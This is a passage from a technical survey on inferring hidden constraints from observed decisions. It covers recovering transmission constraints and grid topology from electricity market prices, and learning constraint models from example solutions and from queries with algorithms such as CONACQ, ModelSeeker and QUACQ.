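Birge, Hortacsu and Pavlin did this for the market run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) (*Inverse Optimization for the Recovery of Market Structure from Market Outcomes*, 2017). That market covers 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba and has more than 2,000 pricing locations (Mercadal, *Dynamic competition and arbitrage in electricity markets*, 2016).

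MISO does not reveal the network constraints, but for each market interval it releases the bids and offers, the quantities produced and consumed, the price at each location and the shadow price of each binding transmission constraint (Birge, *Network Structure and its Impact on Commodity Markets*). These data give only part of the dual solution, because they leave out the shadow prices of the plants' own limits. The observer doesn't need those, since they don't appear in the price formula.

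Real grids lose some power along the way, so the method also gives each location a factor qᵢ, the share of its power that arrives compared with power from the reference location r. For every location and interval, the prices then satisfy

Σₖ hₖᵢμₖ = qᵢpᵣ − pᵢ.

The observer knows μₖ, pᵣ and pᵢ, and the unknowns hₖᵢ and qᵢ are never multiplied together, so the equations are linear in the unknowns. Once the effects are known, a line's limit is the sum of the effects of all the locations' net output in an interval when that line is full.

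With K constraints, each location has K + 1 unknowns. Birge gives a rank condition for recovering them all, which requires as many independent equations as unknowns. An observer could therefore recover a location's effects on 20 lines and its loss factor from its prices in 21 intervals, as long as the shadow prices varied independently enough. If two lines always filled up together and their shadow prices stayed in the same ratio, the observer could recover only a combination of their effects. The observer could learn nothing from the prices about a line that never filled up.

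Birge and colleagues checked the recovered constraints by using them to predict prices and comparing the predictions with actual prices. Birge reports a correlation of 92 percent across a range of cases from 2010 and 2011. This is good evidence that the recovered model captures much of how the market works, but weaker evidence about individual coefficients. Prices across a region tend to rise and fall together with demand and fuel costs, so even a model without line limits would produce prices that correlate with the real ones. Outsiders can't compare the recovered coefficients with the true ones, which are confidential.

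### Using the recovered constraints

A reconstructed market model can predict prices for new bids and demands. Birge suggests also using it to predict how the market would respond to changes in the transmission network, but this needs more information. If the line between west and north failed, all the west's power would take the direct line. The west's effect on that line would rise from 2/3 to 1, so it could sell only 40 units instead of 60. To predict this, the observer would need to know how each location affects the failed line, and could learn that from the shadow-price equations only if the line had been full at some point.

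The model can also help fill gaps in the data, a use that Hortacsu mentions in an early summary of the project. Suppose the north's price is missing from an interval when the eastern price is 60 and the direct line's shadow price is 30. The north's effect is 1/3, so its price must have been 50. If the shadow price were also missing, it could be calculated from the western price.

When K lines are congested and losses are ignored, the system price and K shadow prices determine the price at every location, so prices at K + 1 well-chosen locations are enough to calculate the rest. *Congestion Structure and Exceedance Bounds for Locational Marginal Emissions* (2026) proves a similar result for the extra emissions caused by one more unit of demand at each location. The number of independent observations needed is again at most one more than the number of binding line limits.

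Birge and colleagues also used the constraints to study local market power. A firm's residual demand is the demand left at each price after its competitors have sold all they are willing to sell at that price. Its derivative measures how quickly the firm would lose sales by raising its price. Suppose one firm owns all the eastern plants in the market with two locations. If the line could carry more than 100 units, the firm would sell nothing at any price above 20. With a limit of 60, it can sell 40 units at almost any price, because the line can't carry any more western power. In a case study of the real market, Birge and colleagues found that the derivative was correlated with the coefficients of certain transmission constraints.

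### The cost of assuming no noise

Birge and colleagues assume that the data contain no noise, so the price equations hold exactly. If this were true and they had recovered every relevant constraint, the predicted prices should have matched the real ones almost perfectly. The correlation between them was 92 percent, so the model is only approximate.

Small errors in the data can make the estimated effects very inaccurate when the shadow prices hardly vary. Suppose a location's true effects on two lines are 0.4 and 0.2. In one interval, both lines have a shadow price of 10, so the location's price is 6 below the system price. In the next interval, the second line's shadow price rises to 11 and the gap to 6.2. Solving the two equations gives the right effects, but if an error of 0.5 makes the second gap look like 6.7, the estimated effects become −0.1 and 0.7. The observer would wrongly conclude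 that producing power at this location relieves the first line. More intervals help if the errors are random and the shadow prices vary.

Liang and Dvorkin (2023), in *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets*, criticize earlier inverse methods for ignoring noise. They note that fewer than 0.1 percent of real-time intervals have needed a price correction since 2009, so random errors in published prices are rare. The other source of noise they identify, the difference between the simple linear model and what operators do, is probably a more serious problem. Real market-clearing software includes additional constraints, and operators sometimes intervene by hand. These errors may persist from one interval to the next, in which case more data won't average them out.

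### Inferring the grid from prices alone

Kekatos, Giannakis and Baldick (2013), in *Grid Topology Identification using Electricity Prices*, tried to recover a grid's topology, meaning which locations its lines connect, without seeing dispatch, offers or the lines' shadow prices. Their method relies on the fact that, apart from losses, the price at a location that touches no congested line is a weighted average of the prices at the locations directly connected to it. The weight on each neighbour is 1/x, where x is the connecting line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes the flow of power. For example, the north touches no congested line, and its price of 35 is halfway between its neighbours' prices of 20 and 50.

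Voltages in an electric circuit follow the same rule. *Locational Marginal Prices Obey DC Circuit Laws* (2024) uses this analogy and treats congested lines as the power sources. It calculates all the price differences from the topology, the reactances, and the position and strength of the sources. Kekatos and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from the prices.

They put the prices, measured relative to the reference location, in a matrix Π with a row for each location and a column for each interval. Another matrix, B, describes the grid. Its entry for two different locations is −1/x if a line connects them and zero otherwise, and its diagonal entry for each location is the sum of 1/x over all the lines there. Ignoring losses,

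BΠ = S,

where S can be nonzero only at the ends of congested lines. If every reactance in the example is 1, the rows of B are (2, −1) for the west and (−1, 2) for the north, and their prices relative to the east are −30 and −15. Multiplying gives −45 for the west, which is at one end of the congested line, and 0 for the north.

Any B fits the prices exactly, because the observer can always set S equal to BΠ. The observer therefore looks for a pair of matrices that are both sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero. This makes sense because most pairs of locations have no direct line and few lines are congested. Counting the nonzero entries would lead to an NP-hard problem, so Kekatos and colleagues minimize their absolute sizes instead. The version in *Online Energy Price Matrix Factorization for Power Grid Topology Tracking* (2014) is:

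minimize Σ|Sᵢₜ| + κ₁ Σ|Bᵢⱼ| − κ₂ log det B subject to BΠ = S.

The second sum covers only the off-diagonal entries, and the observer chooses the weights κ₁ and κ₂. B must be positive semidefinite, with no positive off-diagonal entries and no diagonal entry above 1. Doubling both B and S would fit the prices equally well, so the prices don't determine the overall scale of the reactances. The upper limit of 1 sets that scale by convention. The log-determinant term keeps B from shrinking to zero. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can reliably find the best solution, but that solution may not match the true grid.

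In the three-location example, the prices alone don't determine the direct line's reactance relative to the others. If that line had half the reactance, the prices could still be 20, 35 and 50, with a shadow price of 37.5 instead of 45. The prices do show that the north has equally strong connections to the west and the east. Adding the published shadow price would also determine the direct line's relative reactance.

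If no line in a grid is ever congested, prices are the same everywhere apart from losses, so they reveal even less. Adding prices to the dispatch data might not have revealed the line missing from the network that Ren and colleagues recovered.

### How well topology recovery worked

The first test used one day of simulated prices for a standard 14-location grid, which was congested in 168 of the day's five-minute intervals. Kekatos and colleagues hid 10 percent of the prices and chose the penalty weights that best reconstructed them. This version of the method also penalized the rank of S, which is low when its columns are combinations of a few patterns. The later version dropped this penalty because S has the same rank as Π when B is invertible.

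The second test simulated a 30-location grid with 41 lines, using real demand data. It had 240 usable intervals, but only three lines were ever congested. The prices therefore contained at most three independent patterns, and more intervals with the same congested lines would not have added another. For a location away from those lines, there are at most three equations for its connections to 29 possible neighbours, so the method has to rely on its preference for sparse matrices to choose among the many solutions that fit.

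Kekatos and colleagues chose the penalty weights by assuming they knew the average number of lines per location, 2.68. The weights they selected gave 2.7, but others they tried gave averages from 0.4 to 6.5. Getting roughly the right number of lines is therefore no evidence that the method works. They compared the true and recovered matrices visually and didn't report how many lines were correct.

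Kekatos and colleagues also simulated a month of prices and replaced two of the grid's lines halfway through. An online version of the algorithm, which updates its estimate of the grid after each new set of prices, promptly detected one of the replacements. It had wrongly shown the other new line as present before the change, but its estimates improved afterwards. This suggests prices can reveal some grid changes, at least in simulation. They left open when prices identify a grid uniquely.

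The method also depends on only a few lines being congested. Kekatos and colleagues cite California, where typically only two lines were congested, but *Loop-OPF* (2026) notes that congestion patterns often vary drastically within a day. More varied congestion would make S less sparse but would also give the observer more independent price patterns. *A Holistic Approach to Forecasting Wholesale Energy Market Prices* (2018) builds on the same factorization to forecast prices, which may sometimes work well enough even if the recovered grid is incorrect.

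### Grouping locations into local markets

Someone who only wants to know which firms compete with each other may not need the network. Mercadal studied how generators in the MISO market responded to a 2011 rule change that attracted more financial traders. She needed each generator's residual demand, which depends on which competitors can reach the same buyers. She assumed that the market consists of several independent local markets and used a clustering algorithm to group locations whose prices were highly correlated, rather than recovering the constraints.

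Mercadal chose among possible groupings by simulating the prices and quantities that would result if each group cleared separately, and comparing them with the real ones. She found that the groups fitted the data fairly well. This check is useful because prices in two places can be correlated without any trade between them, for instance if both depend on the cost of gas.

The groups are easier to interpret than thousands of coefficients, but they leave out some of the physics. When the direct line in the three-location example is full, the north's price is always the average of the other two. A grouping into independent markets would have to put the north with the west, with the east or on its own, and none of these fully represents that relationship. Fixed groups also can't represent a line that is full in the afternoon but not at night. They can help estimate average competition, but they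 don't show how much more power a line could carry or what would happen if it failed.

### What grid operators disclose

US operators publish prices and schedules so that participants can see how the market works. MISO also publishes bids and offers, which helps observers avoid confusing costs with constraints, a problem that complicates estimates of consumers' power limits. The operator minimizes the cost implied by the offers, so an observer can use that cost as the objective even if it differs from the plants' real costs.

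Birge attributes the secrecy about the network to the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. Kekatos and colleagues describe two risks that help explain such secrecy. An attacker needs detailed knowledge of the network to feed false measurements to a grid operator undetected, and a trader who knows which lines are congested may be able to manipulate the market. *Inverse Optimal Power Flow* examines how much of this information outsiders could reconstruct from data that are harmless on their own, such as five-minute prices and the hourly output of power plants.

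Other studies assume the network is known and estimate the generators' costs or offers. Liang and Dvorkin point out that a generator's offer affects the price only when that generator would supply the next unit of electricity, so the observer needs intervals in which different generators would do so. *Generator Cost Coefficients Inference Attack via Exploitation of Locational Marginal Prices* (2025) treats recovering costs as a security threat. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) compares a probabilistic method with inverse optimization, which gives fast estimates but leaves out random bidding and plant outages.

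European markets publish some network constraints, but the historical data are sparse. Puiu and Hauser (2021), in *Principled Data Completion of Network Constraints for Day Ahead Auctions*, filled in missing values by estimating the grid's characteristics and the changing conditions behind the published constraints. Because they had some true values, they could test the estimated constraints directly instead of relying on price predictions. On data not used for fitting, the relative error was 25.4 percent for the coefficients and 18.1 percent for the remaining capacity of the lines.

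## Acquiring constraints from examples

Many decisions have no published price, and some have no cost to minimise. A school timetable, for example, may either work or not, and the school's records show which attempts worked. Constraint programming is a way to state and solve such problems. The modeller lists the variables, gives each a finite domain of possible values, and adds constraints that specify which combinations of values are allowed. Together the constraints form a constraint network, and a solution is an assignment of values that satisfies all of them.

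Writing such a network takes expertise, so researchers in constraint acquisition try to infer it from examples of solutions and non-solutions. Without an objective, the observer can't infer that better decisions were infeasible. The observer relies instead on a list of candidate constraints, called the bias, and assumes that it includes the true constraints.

### Learning by elimination

Suppose the workshop cuts, paints and packs each order, and does each job on one of four days. The variables x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the days of cutting, painting and packing. For each pair of jobs, the observer considers three rules: the first job is no later than the second, it is no earlier, or the two are on different days. This gives nine candidate rules and 2⁹ = 512 possible networks.

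CONACQ, which Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues presented in *A SAT-Based Version Space Algorithm for Acquiring Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2005), learns from both accepted and rejected schedules. If the workshop accepts a schedule, CONACQ rules out every candidate constraint that the schedule violates. If the workshop rejects a schedule, at least one of the candidates that the schedule violates must be a real constraint.

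| Schedule (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | Accepted | All three "no earlier" candidates are false |
| (4, 4, 4) | Accepted | All three "different days" candidates are false |
| (3, 2, 1) | Rejected | At least one of x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ ≤ x₃ and x₂ ≤ x₃ is real |
| (1, 2, 1) | Rejected | x₂ ≤ x₃ is real |
| (3, 1, 3) | Rejected | x₁ ≤ x₂ is real |

To store all the networks that fit, CONACQ gives each candidate c a variable a(c), which is true if c belongs to the network. The examples then become a logical formula with two kinds of condition:

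not a(c), for every candidate c that an accepted example violates;
a(c₁) or a(c₂) or … or a(cₖ), where c₁ to cₖ are the candidates that a rejected example violates.

Each solution of the formula is a network consistent with the examples. The formula's conditions have the same form as those Chou and colleagues impose on the cells of a map, but they apply to candidates instead of cells.

To find one network that fits the examples, the observer keeps every candidate constraint that no accepted example violates, then checks that the resulting network excludes all the rejected examples. *Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Koriche and colleagues, 2017) shows that this takes time proportional to the number of examples multiplied by the number of candidates. If the check fails, no network built from the candidates fits, so either a label is wrong or the list of candidates is missing a constraint.

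The observer might never notice a wrong label unless another example exposes it. If someone records (2, 1, 3) as accepted by mistake, the observer deletes the candidate constraint x₁ ≤ x₂. The rejection of (3, 1, 3) would then expose the error, because no remaining candidate could explain it.

The strictest network that fits the examples keeps every candidate constraint not yet ruled out. If the candidates included all the true constraints, this network contains them, so its solutions form an inner approximation of the true feasible region. The constraints already proven to be true define an outer approximation. There is only one strictest network, but the number of loosest networks that fit the examples can grow exponentially with the number of candidates.

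### When only one answer is left

After the five schedules in the table, the formula still has two solutions, because the network may or may not include the constraint x₁ ≤ x₃. Both networks allow the same schedules, because if cutting is no later than painting and painting is no later than packing, then cutting is no later than packing. The observer has therefore learned the region completely.

To recognize this, the observer can add rules about which candidates imply others. The rule that x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ x₃ together imply x₁ ≤ x₃ leaves the formula with a single solution. Bessiere and colleagues prove that once the observer adds every such rule, the formula has exactly one solution if and only if one region is left.

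The rules can also combine evidence from different examples. In one case, adapted here to the workshop, all three jobs must be on the same day. The observer has one accepted schedule and six rejected ones, and each rejection leaves two candidate constraints to choose between. No single rejection proves a constraint, but by using all six together, the rules eliminate every combination of choices except one.

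A complete set of rules can be exponentially large, so in practice the observer uses only short rules. Even deciding whether only one region is left is coNP-complete. Bessiere and colleagues prove this by constructing examples that leave more than one region exactly when a given graph can be coloured with three colours.

CONACQ was tested on small puzzles, with results averaged over 100 runs using random labelled examples. One puzzle was Schur's problem, which asks how to put numbered balls in three boxes so that no box contains two numbers and their sum. For six balls, CONACQ could prove after 70 examples that it had found the correct constraints if it was given 56 rules about how candidate constraints imply one another, but without the rules it had no proof after 1,000 examples.

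The strictest network was often correct long before CONACQ could prove it. In a Golomb ruler, every pair of marks is a different distance apart. For a ruler with four marks, CONACQ had proven only two constraints after 101 examples, but the strictest network already had exactly the right solutions.

Sudoku was much harder, because a random grid is almost never a solution. A 4 × 4 Sudoku has 288 solutions among about 4.3 billion ways to fill the grid. Even when Bessiere and colleagues supplied one correct grid and 100 random ones, the strictest network allowed only 8 percent of the solutions. We would expect this share if the network required each pair of cells to be equal or unequal as in the correct grid, since it would then allow only the 24 grids made by relabeling that grid's numbers. The random grids couldn't correct this, because rejected examples never delete a candidate. A few more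 correct grids, or the chance to choose which grids to ask about, would have helped far more.

### Learning from solutions alone

Organizations usually keep the schedules they used and throw away the failures. With only solutions, an observer can rule out false candidate constraints but never prove that a remaining one is real. The observer can make progress by assuming that real constraints follow regular patterns.

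ModelSeeker, which Beldiceanu and Simonis (2012) describe in *A Model Seeker*, looks for such patterns with the help of a catalogue of global constraints. A global constraint is a named relation that can cover any number of variables, such as "all different". CONACQ leaves these out because each one could apply to any subset of the variables, which would make its list of candidates exponentially long. ModelSeeker considers only regular groups. *Building global constraint models from positive examples* sets out the steps:

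1. Arrange the variables into regular groups, such as the rows, columns or blocks of a grid.
2. For each grouping, search the catalogue for constraints that hold in every group of every sample solution.
3. Rank the matches by how typical they are.
4. Remove constraints that others imply.

For a 9 × 9 Sudoku, the system can describe the rules with 27 "all different" constraints, one for each row, column and block, whereas CONACQ would need 810 constraints on pairs of cells. The fourth step matters because every row also adds up to 45, a fact that already follows from its digits being different.

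A single solution can be informative if it contains a regular pattern. If someone filled a grid with random digits from 1 to 9, the chance that all nine rows would each contain nine different digits would be less than one in 10²⁷, so someone who sees this in one grid can be fairly sure that it isn't an accident. In other problems, a regular pattern could still be a habit rather than a constraint, such as a manager always giving the same person the early shift.

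The tests in *ModelSeeker* covered 230 problems with 4 to 6,500 variables, including puzzles, sports schedules and packing problems. They used 1 to 7,000 sample solutions. Bessiere and colleagues note that the system finds candidate models quickly when a problem is well structured but misses any constraint outside its patterns. It also doesn't prove that its answer is the only one. The user has to choose among the ranked candidates, and so must be able to recognize the right rule on sight.

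*Learning Constraint Programming Models from Data Using Generate-And-Aggregate* (Kumar, Kolb and Guns, 2022) introduces COUNT-CP, which generates expressions from a simple grammar instead of relying on a catalogue, then learns bounds on their values from the data. In the four recorded production plans from earlier, (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), the largest values of x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are 3, 3 and 4, which are the workshop's true limits. The smallest values are 1, 1 and 2. If these count as limits too, the bounds describe exactly the convex hull of the records, which leaves out (3, 0).

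Unlike the hull, bounds on named expressions can carry over to problems of a different size. COUNT-CP first learns constraints for each instance and then groups them into general rules. If a workshop with four workers never uses more than 4 units of labour and one with six workers never uses more than 6, a general rule could limit labour to the number of workers. The system can then learn the rules of Sudoku from 4 × 4 grids and use them to solve a 9 × 9 grid, or transfer staffing requirements from one hospital to another. Kumar and his co-authors found that COUNT-CP quickly learned accurate, compact models on their benchmarks.

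A single bad record can loosen a bound taken from the largest or smallest observed value. Tsouros, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Constraint Models in Constraint Acquisition*, train a classifier to predict whether a constraint belongs to the problem. They can turn some types of classifier into readable rules. They report high accuracy on new instances even when the constraints they learned from contained errors.

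### Numerical constraints and half-spaces

A candidate list can include x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 only if someone thought of those coefficients and that limit. In *Automatic synthesis of constraints from examples using mixed integer linear programming* (2017), Pawlak and Krawiec compute the coefficients and limits from labelled examples. They can use a linear program because the values of x₁ and x₂ are known for each example, which makes the conditions linear in the unknown coefficients. The values of terms such as x₁² are also known, so curved constraints don't make the program nonlinear. Rejected examples need either-or variables like those of Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi, but there is no known objective function to help choose among the regions that fit. A natural alternative is to choose a region with as few constraints as possible.

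For example, suppose the workshop accepts the four plans above and rejects (0, 4), (4, 0) and (3, 2). One linear constraint can't explain this, because (2, 2) lies halfway between (0, 4) and (4, 0), so any half-space that contains (2, 2) also contains at least one of the other two. Two constraints are enough:

x₁ ≤ 3 and 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 11.

If the workshop makes only whole units, these constraints allow exactly the same 13 plans as its three real limits. The model is simpler, but it has no labour limit to update if the available labour changes.

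Finding the fewest constraints is hard in general. Solving a linear program is enough to check whether one half-space fits the examples, but Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1992) that deciding whether two are enough is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the number of variables. With only two goods, a straight line can divide the examples in relatively few ways, so a computer can try every pair of lines.

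Fitting the data is easy if the number of constraints doesn't have to be small, because the convex hull of the accepted examples fits whenever any convex region does. CONACQ also avoids minimizing the number of constraints when it keeps every surviving candidate. Choosing the fewest candidates that explain all the rejections would be NP-hard for CONACQ too.

Constraints that fit the examples may not predict new ones, and learning to predict can be hard whatever form the learned rule takes. Klivans and Sherstov show this in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2009) for regions where the number of half-spaces grows as a small power of the number of variables. An efficient algorithm for learning to classify points as inside or outside any such region would also solve a lattice problem whose difficulty some encryption schemes rely on. The obstacle is computing time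 rather than data, because the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of unknown coefficients. These are worst-case results, so practical problems with few variables or a helpful structure may be manageable.

### Rejected as impossible or as second best

The methods described so far assume that every rejected example is infeasible. In practice, a manager may reject a rota because it breaks a rule or because a better one was available, and the records rarely include the reason. Kumar, Kolb and colleagues (2020) learn the rules and the preferences together from such data in *Learning MAX-SAT from Contextual Examples for Combinatorial Optimisation*.

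In maximum satisfiability (MAX-SAT), every variable is either true or false. A solution must satisfy all the hard constraints, and it earns a weight for each soft constraint it satisfies. The goal is to maximize the total weight. Each example comes with a context, here a temporary restriction such as a nurse being on leave. An example is accepted only if it satisfies the hard constraints and the context, and no other assignment that does so has a larger total weight.

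In one example, two nurses can each be assigned to either of two shifts, but the hospital is closed during the second. The manager accepts a rota with one nurse on the first shift and rejects a rota with both. A rule may limit the shift to one nurse, or the manager may just prefer not to pay for a second. A context in which both nurses had to work the first shift for some outside reason could distinguish these explanations, because the manager could then accept the rota with both only if no rule forbade it.

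Contexts can also fail to reveal a preference. Suppose a manager wants as many of three workers present as possible, but a model gives no weight to the first worker. When the first worker must come in or must stay away, the model still gives the manager's choice, which is to have the other two come. The model's mistake shows up only when the first worker is free to do either. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in an extended version of the paper, therefore require the observed contexts to be representative, meaning that any mistake the model makes in a new context must also appear in at least one observed context. An observer can't check this condition directly, because it depends on the true model.

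Their guarantee has two parts. First, suppose there are m possible constraints. Within a single context, the error on the examples is within ε of the true error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

(C/ε²)(d log(1/ε²) + log(1/δ)), where d = 5(2m + 1)

and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. With enough examples from every context in a representative set, the model with the fewest errors on the examples will also be accurate in the new context. The 2020 proof covered only noise-free labels, while the later one allows labels to be wrong at random with a probability ρ below one half. This multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1/(1 − 2ρ)², or 2.8 when 20 percent of the labels are wrong.

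The second part limits the regret, which is how much value the observer loses by following the learned model. In a given context, the average regret is at most

(W + r)L / (ηk),

where W is the sum of the absolute weights, r is the regret from choosing something infeasible, L is the error rate, k is the number of solutions that the model considers best, and η is the smallest probability with which any possible example appears in the data.

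Both parts offer guarantees, but these are weak in practice. With eight variables and clauses of up to four terms, there are 1,696 possible constraints, so d is about 17,000. If a context leaves ten variables free and every combination can appear, η is at most 1/1,024. For a model with one best solution, an error rate of 1 percent then gives a regret bound of at least ten times W + r, which exceeds the regret of the worst possible outcome. If an infeasible choice would be catastrophic, r is infinite and there is no bound, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

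In experiments, Kumar and colleagues generated random models with 8 to 15 variables and took four labelled examples from each context, two accepted and two rejected. With 100 contexts, their local search algorithm learned models that classified about 85 percent of assignments correctly. About 15 percent of the solutions that were optimal under these models were actually infeasible, and the feasible ones fell less than 6 percent short of the best possible value. An alternative based on mixed-integer programming often found no model within an hour once the training set grew.

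Hiding the contexts from the algorithm made the results clearly worse, and so did using only infeasible solutions as rejected examples. In the second case, the learned models fitted the training data perfectly, but their accuracy fell to 53 percent and nearly half of their best solutions were infeasible. The perfect fit may be because a model with rules but no preferences can fit such data. When every rejected example was feasible but suboptimal, the results were about as good as with a mixture of both kinds. This is encouraging for organizations whose records contain suboptimal decisions but few infeasible ones.

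On five harder problems with 20 variables, models learned from 2,000 examples in about six hours of computing had best solutions that were infeasible 27 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a random classifier. Someone would still have to check each recommendation before using it. *Learning Mixed-Integer Linear Programs from Contextual Examples* (Kumar et al., 2021) applies the same approach to problems with numerical constraints, where the algorithm must learn a cost vector and a polytope.

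## Acquiring constraints by asking questions

CONACQ made little progress on Sudoku with random grids, but an observer who can ask someone questions doesn't have to rely on existing examples. The workshop's manager may be able to recognize a good schedule without being able to list the rules for one, so the observer can choose informative schedules and ask the manager whether each one is good.

The simplest question is a membership query, which asks whether a complete assignment satisfies the constraints. Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues (2013), in *Constraint Acquisition via Partial Queries*, point out that the number of membership queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For example, on a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits, each wrong code rules out only itself, so finding the right one could take nearly 10 billion attempts. If each dial could be tested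 separately, 90 attempts would always be enough.

Partial queries allow this kind of test, and Bessiere and colleagues built an algorithm called QUACQ (for Quick Acquisition) around them. A "yes" to a partial query means only that the given values break no rule. Suppose the workshop opens on just two days, and painting can't share a day with cutting or packing. Cutting on day 1 and packing on day 2 breaks no rule, so the manager should accept it, even though it leaves no day for painting. If a "yes" also meant that the schedule could be completed, the manager would have to work out the rest of it before answering.

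Partial queries are also easier to check. When Bessiere and colleagues tested QUACQ on Sudoku, the average query covered about 21 of the 81 cells. But QUACQ needed 8,645 queries, and a person who took ten seconds over each would spend 24 hours answering them. A machine can also answer the queries. One company hired a specialist to turn an expert system for diagnosing electrical faults in Airbus aircraft into a constraint model. An algorithm could do that job by querying the expert system.

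### How QUACQ works

QUACQ starts with a list of candidate constraints and an empty network, then repeats these steps:

1. Find an assignment that satisfies every constraint learned so far but violates at least one remaining candidate. If there is none, stop.
2. Ask whether the assignment is acceptable.
3. If the answer is yes, delete every candidate that the assignment violates.
4. If the answer is no, use partial queries to find the variables of one broken constraint, then find the relation between them. Add this constraint to the network.

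If the answer is "yes", at least one candidate constraint can be deleted. If it is "no", the assignment must violate a constraint not yet learned, because it satisfies all the learned ones.

To find which variables are in the broken constraint, the observer removes about half of the values from the refused assignment and asks again. If the answer is still no, the remaining values break a constraint. If the answer changes to yes, at least one of the removed variables is in the broken constraint, so the observer puts some of them back and continues.

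Several relations may explain why those variables' values were refused. If the manager rejects a schedule with two jobs on the same day, the jobs may have to be on different days, or the first may have to come before the second. Asking about a schedule with the second job on an earlier day distinguishes the two rules.

Suppose the workshop schedules cutting (x₁), painting (x₂) and packing (x₃) over three days. The fumes from painting prevent anyone from cutting or packing on the same day, so the true constraints are x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃. For each pair of jobs, the observer considers two candidate constraints, "equal" and "different". A dot marks a job that the query leaves out.

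| Query | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | No | At least one of x₁ ≠ x₂, x₁ = x₃ and x₂ = x₃ is real |
| (1, 1, ·) | No | x₁ ≠ x₂ is real |
| (1, 2, 1) | Yes | x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and x₁ ≠ x₃ are false |
| (1, 2, 3) | Yes | x₁ = x₃ is false |
| (1, 2, 2) | No | x₂ ≠ x₃ is real |

Five queries settle all six candidates. No partial query is needed after the last refusal, because (1, 2, 2) violates only one of the remaining candidates. The original QUACQ would also have asked some questions with predictable answers, such as whether cutting on day 1 is acceptable by itself. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) introduced QUACQ2, a new version without such questions.

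### How many questions it takes

Let the true network have m constraints on n variables, and let the observer choose from r relations (such as "equal" and "different"), which produce b candidates in all. If each constraint involves only a few variables, QUACQ needs at most

O(m(log n + r)) queries to find the true network, and
O(b) queries to prove that nothing is missing,

where O means "up to a constant factor". The log n term is the cost of finding the variables of one constraint by repeated halving, and r is the cost of finding the relation between them. The observer pays both for each of the m constraints. The bound for the proof is b because every accepted query deletes at least one candidate. For QUACQ2, the number of relations counts as fixed and the total is O(m log n + b).

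Finding the variables of a constraint on two of Sudoku's 81 cells takes at most about 25 queries. In practice, QUACQ averaged about 11 queries per constraint for the whole process. Accepted queries also tend to delete many candidates at once. QUACQ2 had 19,440 candidates for Sudoku and needed 6,942 queries.

Bessiere and colleagues also show that when the only relations are "equal", "different" and "greater than", QUACQ2's worst-case number of queries is within a factor of log n of the best possible. That number can still be large. To be certain that a constraint is real, the observer needs a refusal that no other real constraint would have caused, and no single refusal can do this for two constraints. A method that relies on yes-or-no answers and makes no further assumptions therefore needs at least one refusal for every constraint that the others don't imply.

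Even this minimum is high for one benchmark timetabling problem. It has 48 exams, each of which needs its own combination of room and time, and exams for the same semester must be on different days. This gives 1,128 constraints, one for each pair of exams, and none follows from the rest. An exam officer would have to refuse at least 1,128 proposals, which would take more than three hours at ten seconds each. Any proposals the officer accepted would add to that time.

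Proving that nothing is missing can also take a lot of computing time. Near the end, almost all assignments that satisfy the learned constraints also satisfy the remaining candidates, so finding an exception can be very hard. The basic version of QUACQ2 found a correct Sudoku network in all ten runs, but then searched for an hour each time without finding another query. A version that accepted a shorter partial query after one second completed the proof in every run, and generating all its queries took less than three minutes.

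### Learning more from each refusal

The schedule (1, 1, 1) breaks both of the workshop's rules, but QUACQ would learn only one of them from the refusal. The MULTIACQ algorithm looks for every real constraint that a refused assignment violates. This saves work in generating new queries, but the number of partial queries per constraint is proportional to the number of variables, whereas QUACQ needs only a few more per constraint when the number of variables doubles.

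In *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition*, Tsouros and Stergiou (2021) combine the two methods in MQUACQ, which learns as many constraints from each refusal as MULTIACQ but needs only a logarithmic number of queries to find each one. They report that it asks considerably fewer queries than either earlier algorithm and generates them up to ten times as fast. A later version, MQUACQ-2, also uses patterns in the constraints it has already learned.

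The table compares query counts for Sudoku and for Jigsaw Sudoku, in which irregular shapes replace the square blocks.

| Puzzle | Method | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | QUACQ, any informative assignment | 9,593 |
| Sudoku | QUACQ, assignments that violate many candidates | 8,645 |
| Sudoku | QUACQ2 | 6,942 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | QUACQ2 | 6,880 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | MQUACQ-2, standard solver | 6,458 |
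| Jigsaw Sudoku | MQUACQ-2, customized solver | 5,042 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | QUACQ2, rows and columns already known | 1,715 |

These figures come from several studies, so small differences mean little. The two QUACQ tests also used a list only a third as long as those in the other tests. The MQUACQ-2 results show that how a program searches for its next query can matter about as much as how it handles refusals.

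Prior knowledge gives the largest reduction in the table. If the observer already knows that the digits in every row and column must differ, QUACQ2 has to learn only the rules for the irregular shapes. ModelSeeker could supply the row and column rules from a few solved puzzles. In a radio frequency problem, knowing 90 percent of the constraints in advance reduced the number of queries from 1,168 to 13. Asking questions is therefore most practical for completing a partly built model.

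An observer who needs only one acceptable solution can stop as soon as the user accepts a complete assignment. Bessiere and colleagues used QUACQ in this way to solve five Sudoku puzzles in a row, keeping what it learned from each. The puzzles took 3,859, 1,521, 687, 135 and 34 queries.

### Growing the problem and guessing what is real

*Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros, Berden and Guns, 2023) reduces the size of the problem in a different way. Its algorithm, GROWACQ, starts with a single variable and adds the others one by one. At each stage it runs an existing method such as MQUACQ-2, but considers only candidate constraints that involve the new variable. For Sudoku with six possible relations, it considers at most 480 candidates at a time instead of 19,440.

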